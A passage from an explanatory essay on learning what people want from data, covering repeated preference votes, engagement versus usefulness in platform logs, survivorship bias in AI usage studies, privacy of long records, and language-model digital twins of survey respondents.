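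A "no preference" button reveals people who have no preference, which repeated comparisons don't do. Saravanan and colleagues show that an analyst needs both the repeats and the button to measure uncertainty, firm disagreement and indifference. A developer can average out uncertainty, might offer different answers to people who firmly disagree, and should probably ask a better question if nobody cares. The paper's experiments use artificial data built to match the theory, so researchers still need to measure how real raters divide among the three.

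### How many repeats are enough?

If no finite number of repeats determines the average utility exactly, an analyst can still ask how many will get the ranking right. A person's utility difference is her log-odds of choosing A, divided by c, and with q = 1 − p the log-odds equal

log(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The average of the first d terms depends only on the first d moments, so d votes per person are enough to estimate it. The terms left out shrink geometrically because utilities lie between 0 and 1, which keeps each person's p from getting too close to 0 or 1. In the first column of the table, the running total favours A for the first five terms and B from the sixth onwards. Given enough people, six votes from each would therefore suffice to rank the two answers correctly.

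Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of votes per person must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right. They also give methods that need no more than this. Each time Δ halves, the analyst needs only a fixed number of extra votes per person. This number depends on c and can be large. For c = 4 and Δ = 0.02, their general limit on the error falls below Δ only after about 130 votes per person.

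They compare four estimators:

- The obvious method estimates each person's utility difference, keeps it between −1 and 1, and averages the results. If someone's true difference is 1, chance can push her estimate down but never up, so the average is biased. Halving Δ then quadruples the votes needed from each person.
- A second method drops the limits. If A wins W of a person's d votes, it uses H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. With three votes for A out of three, this gives 1.83, whereas the ordinary log-odds would be infinite. Its average equals the first d terms of the series exactly, and dividing by c turns it into a utility difference.
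- A third method keeps the limits but recalibrates each of the d + 1 possible estimates, so that they are nearly right on average whatever the person's true preference.
- The last method asks most people for only one or two votes and a few people for many. It uses the fact that pᵏ is the chance of choosing A k times in a row, and it gives more weight to the rare long sequences to make up for their rarity.

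In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, the last method used between 1 and 2.24 votes per person on average. This makes repetition look much more practical, although a few people still have to answer the same question many times. The number of people needed also grows with 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao also simulated repeated votes using utilities fitted to Arena votes, grouped into 30 kinds of prompt. When they reweighted the prompts to make the problem harder, the obvious method performed much worse, but the other three did not.

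The assumption that repeated votes are independent is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who sees the same two answers again may remember her first choice and repeat it. If everyone did this, 50.9% of people in each of the table's three populations would vote for A twice and the rest would vote for B twice, so the repeats would not help distinguish the populations. Gölz and colleagues allow for this possibility in their model. Showing her new answers from the same two chatbots would help, but she would then be judging different answers.

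The methods also assume that c is known and the same for everyone. A person who chooses A 77% of the time could prefer it by 0.3 if c is 4, or by 0.6 if c is 2. If careful raters have a higher c than careless ones, the analyst will mistake some of their care for stronger preference.

### Getting more from a single vote

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal differences in preference that don't show up when they choose between two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length or formality. Suppose half of all users like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. The vote between any two answers would then split evenly, as it would if users were divided in the same way over formality or didn't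 care about either feature.

Suppose each person now chooses once among a long, a medium and a short answer. The utilities (already multiplied by c) are 2, 0 and −2 for half of the people and the reverse for the other half. The long and short answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. One choice per person is therefore enough to show that people are divided, because few of them choose the medium answer.

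Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices can identify the whole distribution of weights. This requires that the answers vary enough in every feature, that people's tastes are unrelated to which answers they see, and that the logit formula holds. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) concludes that asking people to choose the best of three answers can identify how preferences for different answers are correlated, but asking them to compare pairs can't.

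The paper's experiment shows how far this is from practice. It used simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. The method sorts users into types and trains a model for each type.

| Share of preferences predicted correctly | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
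| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known in advance, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option improved predictions for the two opposites, but those predictions were still much closer to guessing than to what was possible when the types were known.

Varied questions can partly substitute for repeated ones. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) finds that one comparison per person identifies the average preference. This seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, but the assumptions differ. Ge and colleagues represent each person's tastes as an arrow in a space of features, with every arrow the same length. They also assume that the analyst can ask about a difference between two answers in any direction, and that people always vote for the answer they prefer. If one person voted on differences in every direction, the average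 of the differences she voted for would point along her own arrow. Averaging over many people who each vote once therefore gives the average arrow. Two votes per person, on different pairs, identify the whole distribution of arrows.

Giving every arrow the same length means deciding in advance to weight everyone's preferences equally, however strongly each person feels. That may be a fair rule for adding up votes, but it is doubtful as a description of people, because some raters care far more about chatbot answers than others do.

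Analysts may be able to measure strength of preference directly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to decide, since a strong preference usually produces a faster choice. Under its model of decision-making, anonymous votes with response times are enough to recover the population's average preference without repeated votes from the same person. Standard data sets don't include response times, although they would be easy to record. Long answers also take longer to read, so analysts would have to separate reading time from decision time.

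Siththaranjan and colleagues instead look for signs of disagreement in ordinary votes by fitting a distribution of utilities to each answer rather than a single score. They tested this on a data set in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness votes, 77% for the harmlessness votes and 53% for the two combined. The method had no information about which quality each rater was judging. It assumes a particular shape for the distribution, so a developer can use it to detect that something is missing but not to identify what.

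### When an average is what you want

A company that offers everyone the same default chatbot can't give each user their favourite answer, so it has good reason to want an average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single chatbot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled votes rank answers by average utility if people's tastes vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. This condition might roughly hold when raters disagree because of mood or carelessness. It fails in the Pell Grant example, where one answer matters enormously to a few people and the alternative doesn't.

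*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) improves on standard RLHF by fitting only which answer wins each comparison, ignoring the margin. In a simulation with artificial personas, standard RLHF disagreed with the population's true preferences 12% of the time, and the new method disagreed 8% of the time. Many developers would accept the 88% agreement that standard RLHF already achieved. The new method also relies on people's tastes being fairly symmetric around the average. With the 60% who prefer A by 0.3 and the 40% who prefer B by 0.5, it would still choose A, although the average preference slightly favors B.

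It is also debatable whether strong preferences should get their full weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a vote limits their influence. The limit is imperfect, because a Borda count gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. In the earlier example, a supporter of X could help it by voting for Z over Y.

None of this gives the company one particular user's preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from her would identify her weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and realistic reward models have a great many. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) needs fewer comparisons from each user because it also uses other users' comparisons, assuming that everyone's tastes depend on a few shared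 features of the items.

### A preference for an answer

Even if an analyst solved all these problems and knew exactly how often each person would choose each answer over every other, those choices would still be judgements of single answers, which people make before they find out what the answers lead to.

A woman learning to program asks for help with an exercise and is shown two answers, a complete solution and a hint. She chooses the solution 90% of the time, a log-odds of 2.2. Convenience may add 3.5 to that figure and her wish to become a programmer may subtract 1.3. Another user, who has no such wish and for whom convenience adds 2.2, would choose the solution just as often. As with the student who might enjoy studying or might want to pass, the votes give only the sum of the present reward and the future one. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the sum but doesn't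 separate the two rewards. If she doesn't realise that copying solutions will slow her down, her wish may not affect her votes.

A chatbot that learned from such votes would give both users complete solutions. The second user would be happy with this, but the first might find a year later that she still can't program.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that in interactive systems, people's preferences apply to whole trajectories rather than isolated responses. It describes a method that compares segments of a conversation, on the grounds that single turns are too short and whole sessions too coarse. Comparing segments should help when the user's task ends within the conversation, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug. But learning to program takes many conversations, and much of the evidence about whether a user wants to learn is in what they do between those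 conversations.

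## Platform logs: sessions, return visits and users who leave

A service that asks people to sign in can link a user's conversations, so its records of her may cover months or years. Steinhardt and Evans think such logs suit IRL better than videos or history books do, because a website can store exactly what was on the screen and what the user clicked. But the service may fail to link a person's sessions, and it doesn't record what she does elsewhere or after she leaves.

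A thousand visits may come from a thousand people, or from ten people who each visited a hundred times. Someone who reads on a laptop and a phone without signing in looks like two people, while two flatmates who share an account look like one person with an odd mixture of interests.

Missing data on what people do off the platform is harder to correct for. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia for a class. The log probably includes the reading, but is less likely to include the final exam, her passing grade or the internship she gets because she did well. Some people's e-mails would supply some of the missing events, but the reading would still be heavily overrepresented.

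Adding more students would not make up for what the log misses, because most of the effort is online and most of the reward is offline. A million students would supply a million records of reading and hardly any exams. More students would help if the log were instead missing a random third of everything. In the 99-day example, an analyst could think that the person enjoyed dull work, and only day 100 would show the mistake. If day 100 happens offline, nothing in the log contradicts the analyst.

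The log doesn't show why the reading stops, either. The student may have passed, dropped out or bought the textbook.

### The party guest and the potato chips

More use of a platform doesn't always mean people got more of what they wanted, even while they were on it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

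Their model divides a user into an impulsive self (system 1) and a considered self (system 2). She views items one at a time. After each item, her considered self is still interested with probability q. An item is worth v to her on average while she is interested and nothing afterwards, and by viewing it she always gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead. Each item has a probability p of pulling her on to the next one before her considered self can intervene. Once her interest has run out, she leaves at the first item that doesn't pull her on.

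On average she views 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't visit at all.

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1, and that the platform tries out two new versions of its feed.

| | Current feed | More interesting | Harder to put down |
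|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is still interested after an item (q) | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that an item pulls her on (p) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Items she wants, per session | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Items she doesn't want, per session | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average session length | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average net value to her | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Both new versions lengthen the average session from three items to five. One version more than doubles what she gets out of a visit, and the other cuts it by two-thirds. Even the full distribution of session lengths can't distinguish them, because it is the same for both. Session length depends on the total of two random waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, and the new versions differ only in which of the two is 75% and which is 50%.

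As the platform makes the feed harder to put down, sessions get longer until p reaches 80%, when they average six items and leave her no better off than if she had stayed away. If p rises further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions always has zero net value for the user. Their model offers an explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. It assumes that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating time spent as a measure of what people want.

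People can stay on a platform longer than they need to without acting on impulse. For example, someone might watch an hour of instructional videos when one short video would have taught her the same thing. Impulse isn't always harmful either, since people may be glad to have seen an item that pulled them in.

A survey could tell the two new versions apart. Of the people who viewed exactly ten items, those with the more interesting feed would have wanted about eight of them, and those with the other feed fewer than three. The average net value of a ten-item session is +14.5 with the more interesting feed and −1.5 with the other. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether reported satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer, or asking people how long they had meant to stay. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they may need only enough to learn which kind of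 feed they have.

This is a good way to detect regret but less useful for long-term goals. People answer the survey right after the session, when a student may still resent a difficult lesson that she will later be grateful for. Kleinberg and colleagues also choose to treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets the chips, but more doubtful for someone who really likes cartoons and thinks she ought to prefer documentaries.

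### Inferring usefulness from return visits

Opening an app next week is more likely to be a considered decision than watching the next video. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to separate what is useful to a person from what merely holds her attention. The researchers, who worked at Meta, model how often a user visits:

visit rate now = μ + sum over past visits of [a₁β₁ exp(−β₁ × age) + a₂β₂ exp(−β₂ × age)]

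Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and "age" is the time since a past visit. On average, each past visit leads directly to a₁ further visits through momentary pull and a₂ through lasting usefulness. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and we assume that pull fades faster. This is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while.

a₁ and a₂ depend on what she saw during the visit. The analyst already has a list of each item's features and tries to infer two sets of weights for each user, one for how strongly each feature attracts her and one for how useful it is to her.

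Suppose she spends one evening on jokes, with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and another on a programming lesson, with a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. We use the fading speeds from the paper's simulations, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, and measure time in days.

| Extra visits per day | After the jokes | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |

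The evening of jokes and the evening with the lesson each lead directly to half an extra visit on average, so counting visits would not distinguish them. The timing of the visits does distinguish them, because the jokes bring the user back sooner and the lesson has more effect a day or two later.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited records of one user's visits would determine both sets of weights under certain conditions:

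- The analyst knows the items' features, and the items shown vary enough to separate the effects of different features.
- What the platform shows her doesn't depend on when she visited before.
- The feed stays the same during at least one stretch of time.
- Pull and usefulness fade at different speeds.

If the two effects faded at the same speed, the visit rate would depend only on a₁ + a₂, much as a student's choice to study reveals only the sum of her present enjoyment and the future gain. The condition on past visits may be the hardest to meet in practice. A feed that shows people its most tempting items when they return after a long absence would violate it.

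The experiments used only simulated users, whose visits followed the same model that the method assumes. The estimates improved with more data, and improved sharply as the gap between the two fading speeds grew. Choosing items by their estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible value in the simulation. Choosing them by the sum of pull and usefulness, a stand-in for engagement, achieved about half that value when pull and usefulness conflicted even slightly.

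One of these tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single user. A real person with ten sessions a day would take 280 years to produce that much data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine people who seem to behave alike into a "super user", then refine the estimates for each person. The super user is another composite agent, although the method otherwise treats every user separately.

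### Other reasons to come back

The proof shows that an analyst can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but interpreting the slow one as usefulness is an assumption. Habit can also last for months, as it can in the career and shopping data. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, and they accept that someone may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve her long-term goals.

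A user may also return because she has no alternative. A student goes back to her university's clumsy website because it is the only place that lists her deadlines. If she would visit at a steady rate regardless of earlier visits, the model can assign those visits to μ. But if each visit creates a need for another, as when she posts a question and must check for a reply, the model would probably count the return as a sign of lasting usefulness.

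Treating a user's departure as a sign of failure is an equally easy mistake, because the last session may have been the most useful one. Someone who finds a job through a website stops visiting it, and someone who has learned how to fix a tap from a video has no reason to watch it again.

Even a drop in visits after good sessions can have several causes. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a model in which people visit more often when the value of what they see exceeds a threshold, and less often when it doesn't. The model also includes an "interest" level that long use depletes, so someone might visit less because she has had too much of something she likes.

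Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, so return visits may still, on average, be a better guide than clicks. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent, and that it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Whether people did what they came for is closer to their goals than whether they return, but it is much harder to observe. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users simply by making each session more tempting.

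### When the casual users leave

People who never return can distort the results even more, because an analyst may not notice they are missing. Suppose 100 people join a service on the same day and all use it equally often for as long as they stay. Half do serious work in 80% of their sessions and never leave. The others do serious work in 20% of their sessions, and half of the people still in that group leave each month.

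| | At the start | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who are serious 80% of the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Users who are serious 20% of the time (on average) | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Serious share of all sessions | 50% | 60% | 68% |

The share will eventually approach 80%, although nobody has changed. An analyst might conclude that people learn to use the service for more serious work or become more ambitious. A single snapshot gives the same impression if similar groups join every month, because people who joined two months ago do more serious work than people who joined today.

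Linked records would correct this. With them, the analyst would find that the remaining 62.5 users had a serious share of 68% when they joined, the same as now. Without links, the analyst knows only that the original group averaged 50%. The 37.5 users who left might have done only serious work or none at all, so those who stayed could have started anywhere between 20% and 80%. Their serious share could have risen by as much as 48 percentage points or fallen by as much as 12.

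On some services, the users who leave are those who succeeded. Students who pass an exam stop using a revision website, while those who fail return to prepare for the resit. Someone comparing new users with returning ones might wrongly conclude that the website makes students do worse.

### New and experienced users of AI assistants

Anthropic (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of its assistant, Claude, in the March edition of its Economic Index. The report covers one week of conversations, from 5 to 12 February 2026, sorted by how long ago the user signed up. People who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. For each additional year since sign-up, users' messages also took almost one more year of schooling to understand.

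These comparisons don't follow the same people over time. Anthropic acknowledges this, noting that early users may always have been different and that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since left. A fairly small number of departures could account for the difference in personal use. For example, if 60 of 100 new users use Claude for personal matters 20% of the time and the other 40 do so 80% of the time, the average is 44%. If 14 of those 40 leave and nobody else does, the average falls to 38%.

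Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of all Claude.ai conversations, even though the comparison by sign-up date suggests that people's use becomes less personal with experience. Anthropic partly attributes the broader shift in use to students being on holiday and to casual users signing up. The rise in personal use and the difference by sign-up date could both occur even if no individual's use changed.

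Anthropic also reports that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people who brought the same kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the country. These checks make it unlikely that the gap exists only because experienced users bring easier tasks. They don't rule out that people who were good at using Claude from the start were more likely to stay. Anthropic thinks learning through experience is a plausible explanation and expects to be able to separate it from these other effects over time.

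OpenAI's large study of its own chatbot, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), has a similar limitation. It found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use. Its main sample is a random selection of messages from people on consumer plans, so it describes messages better than it describes people. If 90 people each send 10 messages a month, all about work, and 10 people each send 210, none about work, then 70% of the messages are unrelated to work, even though 90% of the people use the chatbot only for work.

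The study also reports how different types of use grew within cohorts, groups of people who joined at around the same time. This is an improvement because new people joining can't cause a change within a cohort, but people leaving still can, as they did in the example of the 100 users, who were a single cohort.

In its summary of the study, OpenAI says that cohorts increased their activity over time as the models improved and people discovered new uses. How much can be inferred about individuals from this depends on whether the average includes people who left. An average over everyone who joined can rise only if some of them used ChatGPT more, but an average over people who are still active could rise just because light users left.

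Both companies' studies provide more evidence of what people use an assistant for than of their long-term aims. A student's question about organic chemistry counts as coursework whether she hopes to become a doctor or only needs the credit. A question about running shoes counts as personal even if it is part of a two-year plan to complete a marathon.

Researchers can also ask people directly. Anthropic says in its June 2026 report that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside users' sessions. The report includes the first results of a survey, launched in April, that covers what people would ideally want from AI. Such answers could help explain the behaviour recorded in a log, especially if researchers asked the same people again a year later. But the MIT Media Lab, which studied the emotional side of ChatGPT use with OpenAI, cautions that self-reports may not capture people's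 true feelings, and that meaningful changes in behaviour may take longer to appear than its study lasted.

Other panels follow people across the web, not just on one service. Economists have used desktop browsing records from 2022 and 2023 to compare the same people before and after they began using chatbots. Such records would show that a student moved from Wikipedia to ChatGPT, and perhaps that she later looked at internships, but they still wouldn't show what happened in her exam.

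### What longer records cost in privacy

To follow someone for a year, a service must be able to recognise her each time she returns. Removing her name doesn't make her anonymous, because a long record can identify her by itself. Suppose a service has a million users, each of whom uses it on a random half of all days. Someone who knows whether a friend used it on one particular day can rule out only about half of the users. Someone who knows this for 25 days can almost certainly pick out the friend's record, because the chance that at least one other user has the same pattern is about 3%. Real habits are less random, but real logs contain far more than a yes or no for each day.

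Stored histories are also a target for theft. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT that let an attacker create a shared link that could send them another signed-in user's private data when that user opened it. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $5,000 for the report, which Willison thought was rather low for such a serious problem.

Researchers can reduce these risks. OpenAI says that automated tools sorted users' messages into categories, so nobody on its study read them. The researchers also compared groups by occupation and education in a secure system that showed them only aggregated results. A company could study changes over time in a similar way by linking each person's records internally, counting how many people moved from coursework to paid work, publishing the totals and deleting the links. The totals would give outside researchers the joint distribution that snapshots lack,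 without giving them anyone's history.

This works for questions about a population, but it can't protect a person in the same way when the question is what she wants, because the answer is itself private. For example, a company might correctly infer from a year of conversations that a user plans to leave her husband, even if she has told nobody.

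## Digital twins: predicting one person from a model of many

Analysts usually have only a few observations of the person they want to predict and many of other people. Shrinkage, a standard statistical method for combining the two, moves the estimate based on that person's own data part of the way towards the population average.

### How much weight a short record deserves

Say we want to know how many hours a week a student studies in the long run. The average across all students is 10. Students' long-run figures vary around this with variance τ², and each student's weeks vary around her own figure with variance σ². We have t weeks of records for one student and estimate

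w × her own average + (1 − w) × 10

Her own average misses her long-run figure by an error with variance σ²/t. The population average misses it by however much she differs from other students, which has variance τ² across students. These two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error is

w²σ²/t + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when wσ²/t equals (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/t)

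If τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, two weeks of records get a weight of 1/3 and thirty-six weeks get 0.9. The estimate for a student who averages 13 hours is then 11 after two weeks and 12.7 after thirty-six.

With two weeks of records per student, the average squared error is 2 if we use only each student's own records, 1 if we assume that everyone studies 10 hours, and 0.67 with shrinkage. So data on other people can improve a prediction about one person.

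Shrinking estimates toward the average makes them less accurate for unusual people. A student who actually studies 13 hours a week will get an estimate of about 11, with an expected squared error of 4.2, more than twice the error from using only her own two weeks of data. With these numbers, shrinkage helps everyone whose true figure is within two hours of the average, about 95% of students if the figures follow a bell curve, and hurts the rest. Adding a million more students would make the average of 10 more precise but leave her estimate just as far off.

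The analyst also needs to know τ² and σ², but a snapshot gives only their sum, as it did with the typists. Here the sum is 5, which is consistent with any w from 0 to 1. A second week of data from some of the students lets the analyst separate the two, because the covariance between a student's two weeks is τ². The analyst can therefore use a small panel to judge how far to trust everyone else's short records.

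A hierarchical model estimates all these quantities together. It can also replace the population average with the average for similar people, such as students on the same course. This usually helps, but the estimate for an accountancy student who wants to become a concert pianist will be too close to those for the other accountancy students.

### Sorting people into types

Short traces often record a series of choices instead of a single number. One way to pool them is to assume that people fall into a few types, each with its own aims. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does this with traces that are not labelled by who produced them. The method starts with a guess at each type's preferences and calculates the probability that each trace came from each type. It then re-estimates each type's preferences, weighting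 each trace by that probability, and repeats both steps.

One test of the method used 20 simulated walks across a small grid, half by a walker who likes grass and half by one who likes rocks. Neither could cross water. The method separated the two sets of preferences and correctly identified water as off limits. But it also classified some ordinary squares as off limits because no walk in the data had entered them. If a third walker's goal were one of those squares, the fitted model would give her route a probability of zero.

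This approach requires the analyst to choose the right number of types and everyone to belong to one of them. When someone doesn't, a longer record can increase the probability the model assigns to a wrong type. The two types of student in the section on career choices study on 90% and 10% of days. Suppose we add a student who studies on 70%. After seven days of study and three of rest, Bayes' rule gives a 99.98% probability that she is the 90% type, and the model will keep predicting 90% however long we watch her. With shrinkage, the prediction would eventually follow her own record.

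### Describing people by a few shared factors

A factor model is less rigid because each person can have her own mixture of tastes. In Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, the utility of item j to person i is

xⱼ·βᵢ + αⱼ + λᵢ·fⱼ + noise

Here xⱼ lists the item's known features, βᵢ is how much this person likes each of them, and αⱼ is the item's general popularity. The hidden factors fⱼ are unrecorded qualities that the method infers from correlations in people's choices, and λᵢ is how much this person cares about them. If two people agree on the items both have compared, the model predicts they will tend to agree on the rest.

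The fitting procedure penalises large values of βᵢ and λᵢ, which produces shrinkage. A customer with few purchases gets values near zero, so the model predicts that she will like whatever is popular.

Chen and colleagues applied this to an online wine shop, with wines grouped by region, grape and price. They assumed a customer preferred the kinds of wine she had bought to those she hadn't. Since she may never have come across some of the kinds she hadn't bought, they gave extra weight to comparisons involving wines that customers seldom encounter. The model's recommendations were better than a list of the most popular wines, especially for wines the customer had never bought.

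The model works only if everyone's tastes are combinations of the same few factors. A customer might buy one good Bordeaux a year, always from the year her daughter was born, to open when her daughter turns eighteen. No combination of region, grape, price and style describes this habit. The model would represent her as someone who likes expensive Bordeaux and recommend other vintages.

### Language models as twins

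A digital twin here is a language model that is given one person's answers to many questions and then answers new questions as that person would. The model's training text serves as the population data, and the person's answers as her short record.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected a public data set for building such twins. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves between late January and early March 2025, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The 500 questions cover demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The last wave repeated 88 of the questions to measure how consistently people answer.

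The researchers withheld those 88 questions, then asked the twins to answer them. They scored each answer as one minus its distance from the person's own answer divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, and people's own repeated answers averaged 81.7%.

The twins' accuracy was about 88% of people's own consistency, but random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% on the same relative scale. The twins therefore closed a little over half of the gap between random answers and people's own consistency.

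### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put new questions to the same people and to their twins. They ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They also tested two simpler versions of each twin, one with no information about the person and one with only 14 demographic facts.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
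|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over using her demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it is still weak, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

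Two sets of digital twins can be equally accurate but differ in correlation. Peng and colleagues give an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

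The twins' answers also varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Part of this difference is expected, because the best guesses from limited information vary less than the true values. In the study-hours example, students' true figures have a standard deviation of 1, while the best estimates from two weeks of records have a standard deviation of 0.58. If predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, the squared error is smallest when the predictions' standard deviation is r times that of the answers. But a simulated population needs the full spread, so twins that give the best guess for each person will look too uniform as a group, and making them more varied will make the individual guesses worse.

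A more serious problem is that a twin's answers shrink towards what the language model would say by default, rather than towards the measured average of real people, as a statistician's estimate would. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of full twins were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The twins' average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the human average. By the researchers' comparison, a sample of roughly ten people would estimate the human average equally well.

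The default can be far from human behaviour. One question in the original survey was whether to take a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the recipient, against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. Toubia and colleagues report that about 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

### Two hours of conversation

Long interviews give considerably better results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The latest version of the work uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each participant.

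An earlier version became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is normalised, meaning that the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. The adjustment is sensible, because a twin shouldn't be expected to match answers that the person would change within two weeks. But it makes weak methods look strong, as the latest figures show. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

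| Method | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the same answer has a normalised accuracy of 75% and uses no information about anyone in particular.

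Normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time will match her own earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always answered yes for her would be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118% (80/68).

Even on the strictest of these measures, the interviews helped a lot. Park and colleagues tested whether each twin resembled its own person more than it resembled a model with no personal information. Twins built from demographics agreed with that model 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

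The researchers then trained an open model on other participants' data, including their answers to the questions it would predict. The model matched 62.2% of a new person's answers when given only her demographics, and 75.2% when also given her interview and survey answers. Pooled data were much more useful when the analyst also knew a lot about the individual. The interviews didn't need to last two hours, though, because twins built from a random fifth of each one still matched 67.1%.

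A likely reason for the difference from the 19 studies is how closely the new questions resemble what the model already has. Attitudes to religion or politics go together, so a few answers help to predict the rest, as a few factors did for wine. Many of the 19 studies asked about unfamiliar situations. The conversational format doesn't seem to explain the difference, since survey answers alone did as well as interviews, at 69.3%. Better language models don't seem to fully explain it either, since Peng and colleagues tried several newer ones without much improvement.

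A German study fits this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel and withheld a random fifth of the non-demographic questions from one survey. The prompt therefore contained many answers on the same subjects as the withheld ones. In their best set-up, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own rose from 0.299 with demographics alone to 0.590 with all the available answers.

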